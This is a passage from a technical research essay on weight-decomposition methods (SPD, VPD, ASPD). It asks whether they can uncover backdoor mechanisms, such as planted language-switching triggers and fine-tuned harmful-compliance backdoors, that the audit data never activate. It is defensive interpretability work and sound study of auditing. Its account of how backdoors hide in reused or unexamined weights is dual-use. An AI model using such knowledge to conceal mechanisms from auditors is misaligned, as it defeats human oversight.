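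VPD can also miss a circuit that duplicates another. If either of two circuits is enough to make a model close a bracket, ablating both would change the output, so VPD must mark at least one as important. Marking the other as well would only increase the minimality losses, so the second circuit can end up in dead subcomponents even though it is active whenever the first is. If someone later removed the first circuit to stop the behaviour, the model would still close brackets using the second.

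Finally, even the full training data can lack inputs that activate a particular combination of mechanisms, such as a document with an instruction hidden inside it. A decomposition over those data would not show what the model does with such an input.

### Which weights a backdoor uses

A missing trigger matters less when the backdoor shares more of its weights with the rest of the network. If the backdoor mostly reuses weights that are also active on ordinary text, a decomposition on ordinary text will find most of its parts and miss only the connection between them. Researchers have begun to trace backdoor circuits in models with known triggers.

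Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The researchers used models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and 1,000 English passages published after the models' training data ended. For comparison, they made ten fake triggers per language, each with the same number of tokens as the real one.

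The researchers looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. Attention heads are parallel units in an attention layer that move information between positions in the text. Using a technique called activation patching, the researchers ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the first French or German word became. They repeated this without any trigger, comparing passages that began in French or German with passages that began in English, to find the heads that normally carry the language of a text.

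Three to six of the ten most influential heads were the same in both experiments, depending on the model and the language. Lasnier and colleagues report this as a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by total distinct heads) of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random sets of ten heads would give less than 0.01. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted trigger, so planting the triggers is unlikely to have created these heads.

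Sharing a head is weaker evidence than sharing weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each head passes 128 numbers per position to its output matrix, which can therefore contain up to 128 independent rank-one pieces. A trigger and ordinary French could use different pieces of the same head. Lasnier and colleagues give some evidence against a complete separation. For the head with the strongest overlap, the average output under a trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80 with the average output on ordinary text in the same language, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

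Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. In the two larger models, removing them had almost no effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models, which were trained on a lot of French, have redundant pathways for it. If so, a decomposition might mark one pathway as important and leave the other in its dead subcomponents, as with the two bracket circuits.

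In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They replaced the trigger's token embeddings with random noise, restored one part of the original computation at a time, and measured how much of the shift from English to French came back. Their main experiments used 100 prompts, with five noise samples per prompt.

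The circuit has three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of 32 (numbered from 0), many attention heads move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25 per cent. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that classifiers trained to tell French from English mostly label as English. The MLP in the last layer turns it into French output and accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect. Noise sometimes made the model produce garbled text, so Kulumba and colleagues replaced it with common English words in a second test of 30 prompts, and the main results remained.

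The middle stage suggests that the trigger has its own representation, but the evidence is indirect. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English. They tried to confirm this geometrically, but that direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so they had nothing stable to compare the signal with. The causal result is firmer. Corrupting the last position at any layer removed about 95 per cent or more of the trigger's effect.

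These findings suggest that a decomposition run on text without the trigger would find the last layer's weights for producing French, because ordinary French text uses them. The weights that carry the signal through the middle layers might read directions that ordinary text rarely activates, which would make them hard to recover.

The early layers may fall in between. The trigger worked in at least 96 per cent of cases for five of the six possible orders of its three words, and in about 70 per cent when the order was fully reversed. When the individual tokens were scrambled, only 12 per cent of prompts favoured French, compared with 98 per cent for the real trigger. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word and then add up the three results. A dataset that contained the words separately could therefore use most of the early weights without completing the trigger.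 This is a prediction, since neither study decomposes the model's weights.

Reuse also makes an unseen mechanism easier to overlook. Used subcomponents can absorb a backdoor more easily if it reuses the model's ordinary mechanisms for French than if it writes somewhere new.

Yu and colleagues examined backdoors from fine-tuning, which may work differently. They put three kinds of backdoor into separate copies of each of two models. One made the model label world news as sport, one made it refuse every request, and one made it comply with harmful requests. To find the attention heads responsible, they inserted each head's average output on triggered text into a run on clean text and measured how much more probable the backdoor's output became. They then removed the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3 per cent of the total, and measured how often the trigger still worked.

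| Model | Backdoor | Success before | Success after removing 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Wrong label | 100% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% |

Yu and colleagues summarise these results as a reduction of more than 90 per cent, but only two of the six cases show a reduction that large. In the other four, a good part of the backdoor must run through other heads or the MLP layers. Yu and colleagues also did not test whether the model uses the 32 heads on ordinary text, so the results don't show whether fine-tuned backdoors reuse weights that process ordinary text, as the Gaperon triggers appear to.

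All three studies began with a known trigger, which the researchers needed to compare triggered and clean runs. Lasnier et al. and Kulumba et al. also warn that their findings may not extend beyond language switching. Lasnier et al. leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need dedicated ones.

### Generating and searching for the missing inputs

An analyst without the training data could sample the decomposition dataset from the model itself. A base language model learns to imitate its training text, so its samples should cover much of what that text covered, including unusual subjects. A rare phrase should also appear in the samples about as rarely as it did in the training text. Generating ten billion tokens to find one trigger would take far more computing than running the model on ten billion existing tokens, because the model generates tokens one at a time.

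This may not work at all for fine-tuned backdoors. Yu and colleagues trained their models to produce particular responses to inputs containing the trigger. That training does not teach a model to write the trigger itself, so the trigger might never appear in the model's samples.

Random tokens do not depend on what the model tends to write. If 13.1 billion tokens were drawn at random from the vocabulary of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each token would appear about 260,000 times and each pair about five times. A given three-token sequence would have only a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, and the Gaperon trigger is nine tokens long. Random text would therefore expose most triggers that consist of one rare token, but very few longer ones. It would also put the network into many states that real text never produces, and the decomposition would need subcomponents to explain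 the network's behaviour in those states.

A directed search could find texts that activate the mechanism more often than chance would. It would look for texts that maximise the difference between the outputs of the full network and of the network without the remainder, meaning its Δ-components and dead subcomponents. Adding a text it found to the dataset, along with a few hundred variations, would give training enough examples to adjust the subcomponents. The search would work less well when the used subcomponents have absorbed the mechanism, because removing the remainder then changes the output little, even on text that triggers the mechanism.

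Long triggers are also difficult to find because a gradient-based search improves a text step by step, so it needs some reward for a partly correct phrase. If a backdoor responds only when all its trigger words are present, a text with one of them may score no higher than a text with none. The smooth threshold of a GELU gives a faint gradient even for an inactive neuron, but the effects of text changes on ordinary circuits could easily mask it.

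If the search succeeds, the analyst has the phrase before the decomposition begins. Decomposing on texts that contain it could still show which weights respond to it, whether other phrases would activate the same weights, and what else removing them would break.

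## What the toy models test

Researchers can check whether a decomposition missed a mechanism only if they know which mechanisms the network contains. Braun and colleagues therefore tested APD, and Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD, on small networks with artificial inputs, where they could work out most of the mechanisms in advance. In every case the decomposition data activated all of those mechanisms, usually because the inputs came from the distribution the network was trained on. Neither paper reports an experiment in which the data left a mechanism inactive. The results measure how well the methods separate mechanisms that the data activate, and they are only indirect evidence about mechanisms that the data never activate.

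### Features in superposition

Both papers start with the network that compresses five features into two numbers, and with a larger version that compresses 40 features into ten. The network computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

so the same matrix W compresses the features and, turned on its side, reads them back out. Each feature was present in 5 per cent of inputs, at a random strength between 0 and 1. SPD trained for 40,000 steps of 4,096 inputs, which means that each feature appeared about 8.2 million times. In the five-feature network, it appeared alone in about 81 per cent of those cases.

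The correct decomposition has one rank-one component per column of W. For each column, the researchers found the component whose matching column had the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged these similarities over all columns. They also divided the length of that component's column by the length of the original. Both scores are 1 for a perfect decomposition.

| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
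|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions, but its columns were 7 to 11 per cent too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the minimality loss rewards each component for reproducing some of the interference between features, so every component picks up small amounts of the other columns. APD was also brittle in the five-feature case, which it solved only after the researchers calculated attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original. That change did not help elsewhere. SPD needed less tuning, and its results on these networks did not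 depend on the random seed.

The last two rows of the table come from a variant with an extra matrix, between compression and read-out, that passes its input on unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because methods that model activations can split even this trivial step into ever finer parts. SPD divided the matrix into two subcomponents in the small network and ten in the large one, the fewest that can add up to it. APD failed to find this variant's mechanisms.

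The variant also separates weights that serve one feature from weights that all features share. If feature 5 never appeared in the decomposition data, the other four would still fill both dimensions, and the extra matrix would always be in use. SPD should then describe that matrix as well as before, and could go wrong only on the fifth column of W. This prediction matches what one would expect of a backdoor that uses some of a model's ordinary weights.

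### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues' toy model of compressed computation is a network that computes 100 functions with 50 ReLU neurons. It was trained to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of its 100 inputs xᵢ. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to a vector of 1,000 numbers. A second matrix maps this vector to the neurons, and a third maps the neurons' outputs back to 1,000 numbers, which the network adds to the original vector. Each input was present 1 per cent of the time, so examples averaged one present input.

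APD and SPD both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into one part per function, but they split the output matrix differently. APD divided it into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD divided it into 50 subcomponents, which are nearly all active together and so amount to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer was right. They now believe APD's was wrong because k was poorly chosen, and they note that SPD's parts match the original network's weights more closely.

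SPD's decomposition depends on a setting too. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the coefficient of the importance minimality loss too high, SPD also split the output matrix into about one subcomponent per function. They could reject that result because its importance values were well below 1 and its reconstruction losses were high. For weights that the dataset never activates, every way of splitting them gives the same reconstruction loss, so an analyst would have no such reason to reject one.

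APD had trouble separating functions even though its dataset activated all of them. With k at 1.28 components per input, it spread some functions over several components. With k at 1, more components computed two functions each. In an ablation test, Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random. The error stayed small in most cases when they kept the components responsible for the current inputs, and rose sharply when they removed them. The errors in the first condition fell into two groups because some components had taken on part of a second function, and the error was larger when that function was needed.

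The right answer for this network is also uncertain. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network does not really compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average error of 0.0833 per function. The trained network reaches about 0.06, which had looked like evidence of a more efficient method. Bhagat and colleagues attribute the lower error to the random vectors that represent the inputs, which overlap slightly. Because of this overlap, each output receives small amounts of the other inputs when the network adds the original vector back, and the neurons can lower the error by correcting for this mixing.

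Bhagat and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the overlap with a mixing matrix whose strength they could set. With no mixing, the trained network did no better than the one that ignores half of the functions. As they increased the mixing from zero, the error at first fell almost in proportion. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, the error immediately rose to 0.0833 or above. Most of what the neurons read and write lies in a 50-dimensional space that the mixing matrix determines. They say they have not fully worked out how the network operates.

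The comparisons between the components and the trained weights still hold, since they do not depend on the network's purpose. But the network may not have one mechanism per function, so it cannot settle the disagreement between APD and SPD.

The network probably also contains unused weights by accident. The 100 inputs can fill at most 100 of the 1,000 dimensions that the neurons read from, which leaves at least 900 empty. During training, only weight decay would change the random starting values along those directions. With the learning rate and weight decay that both teams used, an unused weight would shrink by at most 0.003 per cent per step, so it would keep at least 74 per cent of its size after 10,000 steps.

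SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents for the matrix that feeds the neurons, and the functions used all of them. If the starting weights were random, as is usual, any left over along directions that no input uses could go only into those subcomponents or into the difference between their sum and the original matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison would not reveal this, because it measures each subcomponent only along the 100 directions that represent inputs. The subcomponents in these results may therefore already have absorbed unused weights, although those weights are noise and not a mechanism. One could check by measuring how much of each subcomponent's read direction lies outside the space that the inputs span.

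### Several layers and random seeds

Braun and colleagues also divided the 50 neurons between two layers, so that each function uses neurons in both. APD again found components that match functions, and these span both layers, but more of them covered two functions than in the single-layer network. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated this with SPD and added a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions, which was too difficult for APD. SPD again found one group of weights per function on the input side and one large component on the output side.

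SPD's results on these deeper networks varied with the random seed, possibly because some starting values are unfavourable. In the two-layer network, its subcomponents also made the neurons contribute slightly too much, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why. Each function had appeared about a million times during that run. If chance still affects how SPD divides weights that are used so often, it should affect how SPD divides unused weights at least as much, so a single run would be poor evidence about an unseen mechanism.

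### Functions behind a switch

The toy network closest to a backdoor is in an appendix of the APD paper. Braun and colleagues set its weights by hand. Its inputs are a number x between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each of which equals 1 for 5 per cent of inputs and 0 for the rest. Each bit switches on its own function of x, a random mixture of a sine and a cosine, and the output is the sum of the functions that are on. Ten neurons approximate each function, and they are usually spread over two layers. Each neuron takes x and one control bit as input.

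Each function here does nothing until its bit is on, like a backdoor without its trigger. But APD processed 10,000 inputs at each step, so each bit was on in about 500 of them. Even so, the decomposition was hard. Small changes to the settings made the results diverge, and Braun and colleagues picked the run they show from many. In that run, each of the four components mostly captures one function. Some components contain weights absent from the original network, and two lack output weights in one layer, which seem to have moved into other components. Braun and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may come from the hand-written weights, or from a simplicity loss that penalises a component too heavily for using a layer where it has few weights. Bushnaq and colleagues did not include this network in their tests of SPD.

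Suppose someone decomposed this model with SPD on a dataset where the fourth bit is always 0. All the neurons in a layer write to the same output number, so each output matrix has rank one and a single subcomponent can hold all of it. An input with two functions on would need only that one output subcomponent in the layer instead of two, which would lower the importance minimality loss. The fourth function's output weights would be part of that subcomponent. The weights that read x are also a single column that feeds every neuron in the layer, so keeping that column whole would lower the loss in the same way.

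The used subcomponents could not, however, completely absorb the weights that read the fourth bit, because those weights read an empty direction and write only to the fourth function's ten neurons, which no other control bit feeds. An analyst should therefore find a trace of the switch in the remainder, but not the function it controls.

### What happened to spare components

Braun and colleagues used 50 components for 40 features and 200 for the two-layer network's 100 functions, as well as the 130 for the single-layer network, to allow for components that die during training. They do not report how much weight the dead components still carried.

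SPD's spare subcomponents are better documented. Those for the extra identity matrix ended up with negligible weights, as did the 15 spare ones in the five-feature network. This is weak evidence that SPD removes whatever it does not use, because the data activated every direction that the weights read.

A dead subcomponent with sizeable weights would usually contain weights that the network has but the data do not need, though it could also be an artefact. If one dead subcomponent has a weight of 10 along an empty direction and another has −10 along the same direction and writes to the same place, the two cancel and the network has no such weight. An analyst should therefore add up the dead subcomponents of a matrix and measure the sum.

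### Leaving one feature out

The five-feature network would allow a direct test. Someone could train it on all five features, run the decomposition with feature 5 always set to zero, and see where the fifth column of W ends up. W has only ten entries, so it would be practical to repeat the test many times, varying the random seeds for the network and the decomposition and leaving out each feature in turn. As a control, they could decompose the same networks using all five features.

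Each subcomponent uvᵀ contributes v₅u to the fifth column, where v₅ is the feature 5 entry of its read direction v. These contributions add up to the true column, w₅, in one of three ways. A single dead subcomponent may hold nearly all of it, which would count as recovery. Several dead subcomponents may share it, so it appears only in the remainder. Or the subcomponents for the other four features may hold it, which would count as absorption.

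The published scores average over columns, so one missing column would barely lower them. If SPD recovered 39 of 40 columns perfectly and found nothing resembling the last one, the average cosine similarity would still be 0.975. The test should therefore report the missing column separately.

The original network uses W twice, which complicates the test. Column 5 writes feature 5 into the two compressed numbers and also reads those numbers to produce output 5. Leaving out feature 5 stops the first use but not the second, because output 5 must still be correct on every input, and for most inputs the correct value is zero.

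As a result, the dataset does sometimes activate the fifth column. Suppose the columns have length one, the biases are −0.31, and features 1 and 4 are the neighbours of feature 5 on the pentagon. When both neighbours are present and their strengths add up to more than 1, the reading for output 5 rises above the threshold and the network mistakenly outputs a small value for feature 5. This would happen on roughly one input in 900, or about 185,000 times in a run as long as SPD's. The decomposition has to reproduce this error, which requires the fifth column.

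The second use also means that some kinds of absorption increase SPD's reconstruction loss. The fifth column equals 1.62 times the sum of columns 1 and 4, so the subcomponents for features 1 and 4 could absorb it. When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, and both subcomponents are intact, the reading for output 5 is 1.62 − 1.31 = 0.31, which the bias removes. But this input doesn't need the subcomponent for feature 4, so SPD will often ablate it. The reading is then 1.62, and output 5 becomes 1.31 instead of 0.

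Absorbing the fifth column into columns 2 and 3, on the far side of the pentagon, raises the loss less. The fifth column is −0.62 times their sum, so for an input with only feature 1 active, ablation raises output 5 to at most 0.19. The loss is therefore still lower when the fifth column stays separate, though in this case only slightly. This assumes that ablating a subcomponent removes it from both uses of W, which fits Braun and colleagues' description of how a component works in this network. An experiment on the original network could therefore give an encouraging result that would not carry over to networks whose unseen weights are used only once.

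A cleaner test would give the network a separate read-out matrix and decompose only the matrix that compresses the features. The fifth column would then have no effect on any input in the decomposition dataset. As in the three-column layer, SPD's loss would not favour any particular place for that column, so the outcome would depend on the starting values and the faithfulness loss.

A simplified calculation gives a rough prediction. It assumes that every subcomponent has a fixed column vector of length one and starts with no weight on feature 5, and that only the faithfulness loss adds any. With only four subcomponents, the four that the data use must absorb the whole fifth column. Those for features 1 and 4 would respond to feature 5 with a strength of 0.21, and those for features 2 and 3 with −0.54. With 20 subcomponents, as in the published run, 16 are spare. If the spare subcomponents'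 column vectors point in random directions, they would together hold about 84 per cent of the fifth column on average, and the used ones about 16 per cent. Each spare subcomponent would hold only a small share.

| Version of the test | Predicted location of the fifth column |
|---|---|
| Original network, W also reads out | Mostly separate from the used subcomponents |
| Separate read-out, 4 subcomponents | Entirely absorbed by the used subcomponents |
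| Separate read-out, 20 subcomponents | About 84% spread over the dead subcomponents, 16% absorbed |
| Separate read-out, 5 dimensions instead of 2 | Entirely in the dead subcomponents |

In the last version, the network has room to put the five columns at right angles, so no combination of the first four can produce the fifth. All four rows are predicted averages. Individual runs could differ a great deal from them, because real training starts from random values and moves the column vectors.

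If the third row is right, no single subcomponent would be the fifth mechanism, but the dead subcomponents would add up to approximately that mechanism. Each would read only feature 5, because training removes any part of it that responds to the other four features. Their sum would then have rank one and write approximately along w₅. This would recover the mechanism for one missing feature but not for two, because a rank-two sum can be split into rank-one parts in more than one way.

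The test could also compare the methods, since APD's simplicity loss should push the fifth column out of the used components even when the read-out is separate. It would also be useful to lower the rate of feature 5 step by step instead of removing it at once. At one input in a million, the feature would still appear about 160 times in a run of SPD's length, which may or may not be enough to change the result.

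Even if the decomposition recovers the column for feature 5, it may not mark the matching subcomponent as important when the feature appears. The small network that predicts the importance of a subcomponent reading only feature 5 would have received only zeros during training. Once feature 5 appeared, the predicted importance could be anything between 0 and 1, so an explanation built from the important subcomponents might omit the right one. The experimenter should therefore present feature 5 after training and record whether the decomposition uses the recovered column.

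A similar test is possible in a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, and choosing SPD's settings so that the decomposition recovers it. One could instead insert a mechanism that responds to a chosen phrase, then decompose the model once on text with the phrase and once on text without it.

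## What decompositions of language models show

Nobody has a list of a language model's true mechanisms to check a decomposition against, but researchers can measure how well the model works with some of its weights removed and see what goes wrong when the decomposition dataset covers only part of what the model can do.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that an average position in a text used 205 of the 38,912 subcomponents in the VPD decomposition of their four-layer language model. Of all the subcomponents, only 9,972 counted as alive, and the other 28,940, about three quarters, were dead.

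### What the dead subcomponents might hold

| Layer | Alive | Dead | Used at an average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 6,019 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 8,880 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 7,785 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 6,256 | 92.0 |

Many of the dead subcomponents may be empty, since Bushnaq and colleagues recommend providing more subcomponents than the model needs. Others may hold mechanisms that the dataset never activates, or activates too rarely to cross the threshold. Some could duplicate a circuit in use or hold random weight left over from the start of training. The per-layer statistics do not distinguish these cases, because they count subcomponents but do not include the size of the dead ones' weights.

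The decomposition's checkpoint is public, so anyone could measure this by adding up the dead subcomponents of each matrix and comparing the size of the sum with the size of the matrix.

The second layer's query matrix, which helps decide which earlier positions the model attends to, would be a good place to start looking for unseen mechanisms. It has only 15 alive subcomponents, which write into at most 15 of its 768 output dimensions. An unseen mechanism that wrote in a random direction would have 98 per cent of its squared weight outside those dimensions, and VPD's alive subcomponents could not contain that part. The share outside would be 94 per cent for the key matrix, which has 48 alive subcomponents, and 71 per cent for the value matrix, which has 226.

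A large remainder in the query matrix could still be mostly noise left over from initialization. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its initial value during training, so weight decay may have left unused weights at about a fifth of their starting size. An analyst would again need to check the individual singular values, not just the total.

Bushnaq and colleagues also varied the number of subcomponents from half to four times the original. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens, and reconstruction quality barely changed. Adding subcomponents therefore did not make VPD produce narrower mechanisms for text it already accounted for. The largest run would have had about 149,000 subcomponents that were active less often than that, so an unseen mechanism could have been spread across many of them.

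### Running the model without its Δ-components

The Δ-components are the other part of the remainder. Bushnaq and colleagues removed them and measured the loss on held-out text to see how much the model depends on them. A lower loss means better predictions of the next token. They also expressed each loss as the share of pretraining compute the model had used when it reached that loss in its original training.

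| Subcomponents in use, without Δ | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random permitted ablations | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |
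| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

Removing Δ alone raises the loss by only about 0.01. Models improve slowly late in training, so this increase matches the improvement over the last 17.6 per cent of pretraining. A model is likely to learn rare facts and skills late, which suggests, but doesn't show, that Δ contains some of them.

The average loss isn't enough to confirm this. An increase of 0.01 could mean that every prediction is slightly worse, or that one token in a thousand has a loss 10 higher and the rest are unaffected. Only the second pattern would suggest that Δ contains specific abilities. Listing the tokens whose loss rises most without Δ could distinguish the two.

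Even that list would give no information about a trigger that is absent from the held-out text. If the trigger occurred at one position in ten million, and removing its circuit raised the loss there by 5.9, the average loss would rise by 0.0000006, too little to show in a loss reported to two decimal places.

The larger losses further down the table are harder to attribute to the remainder. Keeping only subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss to 2.94, but this switches off alive subcomponents wherever the importance function predicts that the model doesn't need them, along with the dead ones that score zero. Some of the damage must come from wrong predictions about alive subcomponents. A more informative test would keep every alive subcomponent at full strength and remove only the dead ones and Δ, first on the Pile and then on unfamiliar text, such as a language or file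 format that the decomposition dataset lacked. A much larger loss on the unfamiliar text would show that the remainder contains abilities. The test would not detect abilities that VPD had merged into alive subcomponents.

### Adversarial ablations on familiar text

For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues used an adversary that searched for harmful ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents on a batch of 128 held-out texts. The divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320.

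These results show that VPD has not yet cleanly separated the mechanisms that ordinary text uses, but they give little evidence about whether it has found the mechanisms that ordinary text doesn't use. The adversary would get the same divergence whether VPD had isolated such a mechanism or merged it into subcomponents in use, unless an ablation elsewhere pushed activations into the otherwise empty direction that the mechanism reads.

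The evaluation batch also has only 65,536 positions, so a trigger that occurs once per million positions would appear in about one batch in 16.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should be robust to the ablations researchers are likely to perform, on any input "we care about", rather than to every possible ablation. This is a sensible standard for editing a known behaviour. But someone auditing a model for a backdoor cares most about an input they don't have, so they can't check whether the decomposition meets the standard.

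### Decomposing with only part of the data

A deliberately narrow decomposition dataset does not activate most of a model's mechanisms, so researchers can use other text to find out what happened to them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, but it provides limited evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as covering a single layer, and point out that no one applying SPD had measured whether the output survives adversarial ablations.

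A more direct test comes from Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They first returned to the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, with an identity matrix in the middle, and ran the original SPD algorithm on data containing only feature 2. The decomposition was correct for feature 2, but the weights that read the other four features took arbitrary values, and many dead subcomponents had sizeable weights for those features. The paper shows this in a plot of the weights and gives no scores, so it is unclear how the weight was divided between used and dead subcomponents. The result does confirm that SPD need not recover a mechanism when the data leave it inactive, even in a network this small.

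They then tried the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" on a 12-layer language model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model completes them with "np" and "pd". A decomposition trained on these two prompts alone reproduced the model's outputs on them, but ablating any one of its subcomponents badly disrupted the model on general text from the Pile.

This is the closest thing to a demonstration of absorption in a language model. The subcomponents that the two prompts used also contained weights that matter on other text, which the prompts alone did not reveal. Some of these weights may belong to mechanisms that the prompts do activate, though, rather than to unseen ones. Two short prompts use much of the model's general machinery in the same way every time, so SPD could have merged several of the activated mechanisms, and ablating the merged subcomponents would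 also disrupt other text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey fixed the problem by adding a second stream of ordinary text from the Pile. On the two target prompts, their method ablates the Δ-component, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on, and any subcomponent with a high causal importance still adds to the loss. Mechanisms that only ordinary text activates therefore move into Δ. They could then erase both completions by ablating the subcomponents specific to them, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

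They also decomposed the four-layer model with CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, as the target. This produced 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and took about 7 per cent as much computation. A model built from those subcomponents alone had a divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other kind of text tested, including English from Wikipedia. On English it mostly predicted "the", so the ability to write English was evidently in the part that the CSS decomposition left out.

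The second stream contained plenty of English, however, and the method used that stream to determine which weights to leave in Δ. The objective doesn't determine this for a trigger absent from both streams. The method may still handle such a trigger better than VPD does, because it drops the penalty on the size of Δ. Without that penalty, no term in the loss would move the 5 in the layer with weights (3, 5), whose second input is always zero. Most of the 5 would therefore stay in Δ. The rest would be whatever small random weight the subcomponents started with on the second input.

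If the target were all the text that an analyst has, Δ would hold most of the unseen weight, but as one undivided matrix per layer component. Bushnaq and colleagues also have good reason to penalise Δ, because imperfect reconstruction losses could otherwise leave weights in it that the model uses.

Even weights that the target text activates can end up in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number, and randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training so that each layer learned the task. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, since one layer was enough to produce the right answer. To look for the same problem in language models, they compared the effect of ablating a subcomponent in the full model and in a model containing only the active subcomponents. If the effect is much larger in the reduced model, that model has probably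 lost a backup circuit. They found preliminary signs of lost backup circuits for CSS but not for the two import prompts.

Two VPD decompositions of the four-layer model that started from different random seeds divided the weights differently. Vigouroux and Sharkey cite average best-match cosine similarities of only 0.48 for the column vectors and 0.51 for the read directions. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism of rank two or more can be divided into rank-one pieces in many equally good ways. But the data constrain these weights, so a single run is even weaker evidence about the weights that the data don't constrain.

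### Letting activations choose the split

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) introduce activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), a newer method that uses more of the information in the network's activations. ASPD learns rank-one weight components alongside a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector as a short list of active features. ASPD pairs every weight component with one feature and switches the component on only when that feature is active.

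ASPD has two reconstruction losses. One measures how well the features reproduce the activations, and the other measures how well the active components reproduce the output of the weight matrix. VPD instead gets its reconstruction signal from the model's final output, so the signal has to travel back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues argue that ASPD's local signal makes it practical in larger models.

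They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, with 2 billion tokens of text and an average of 32 active components per token. To judge how coherent the components were, a language model read four passages on which one component was active and one on which a different component was active, then tried to pick out the odd passage. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder variant | VPD |
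|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input, layer 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output, layer 13 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention output, layer 17 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

ASPD also did better than VPD at targeted edits. In Qwen 3 8B, Cao and colleagues deleted the components with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured what share of the resulting change fell on that feature. With ASPD, the share was 6.7 times as large as for randomly chosen components. With VPD, it was 0.9 times as large, so the selected components did no better than random ones.

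The comparison may be unfair to VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the coefficient of the importance minimality loss is usually one of the settings that most needs tuning for each new model, but Cao and colleagues started from the same value for all three models. They also tried adjusting it automatically during training, but that left VPD's scores on the two larger models near chance.

Cao and colleagues state that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone do not specify which components match mechanisms "exercised by the model on its activation distribution". They use activations to choose among the decompositions, but activations cannot settle the choice for a mechanism that the dataset never activates. In the layer with weights (3, 5), for example, the second input is always zero in the dataset, so the components (3, 0) and (3, 40) both reproduce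 the layer's output on all of the data.

ASPD also drops the two requirements that the weights-only argument relies on. Its components don't have to sum to the original matrix, and the output doesn't have to be preserved when inactive components are ablated. Cao and colleagues dropped these requirements after testing a loss for each on their transcoder variant. On Qwen 3 8B, the variant's coherence score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 with the faithfulness loss and to 0.22 with random ablations. They still think the ablation loss may have benefits, and leave how to include it for later work.

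Without these requirements, an analyst can't treat the difference between the matrix and the sum of the components as a remainder. Each of Qwen's 36,864 components only has to be correct when its own feature is active, so the difference could be as meaningless as the −3 left over from the invented components for y = 3a.

Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and found components that match the known steps by which it completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" when both names have appeared. This is good evidence that ASPD can describe a circuit that the dataset activates. However, they already knew the circuit and had every prompt they needed, whereas an auditor would have neither advantage.

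### A test with a planted trigger

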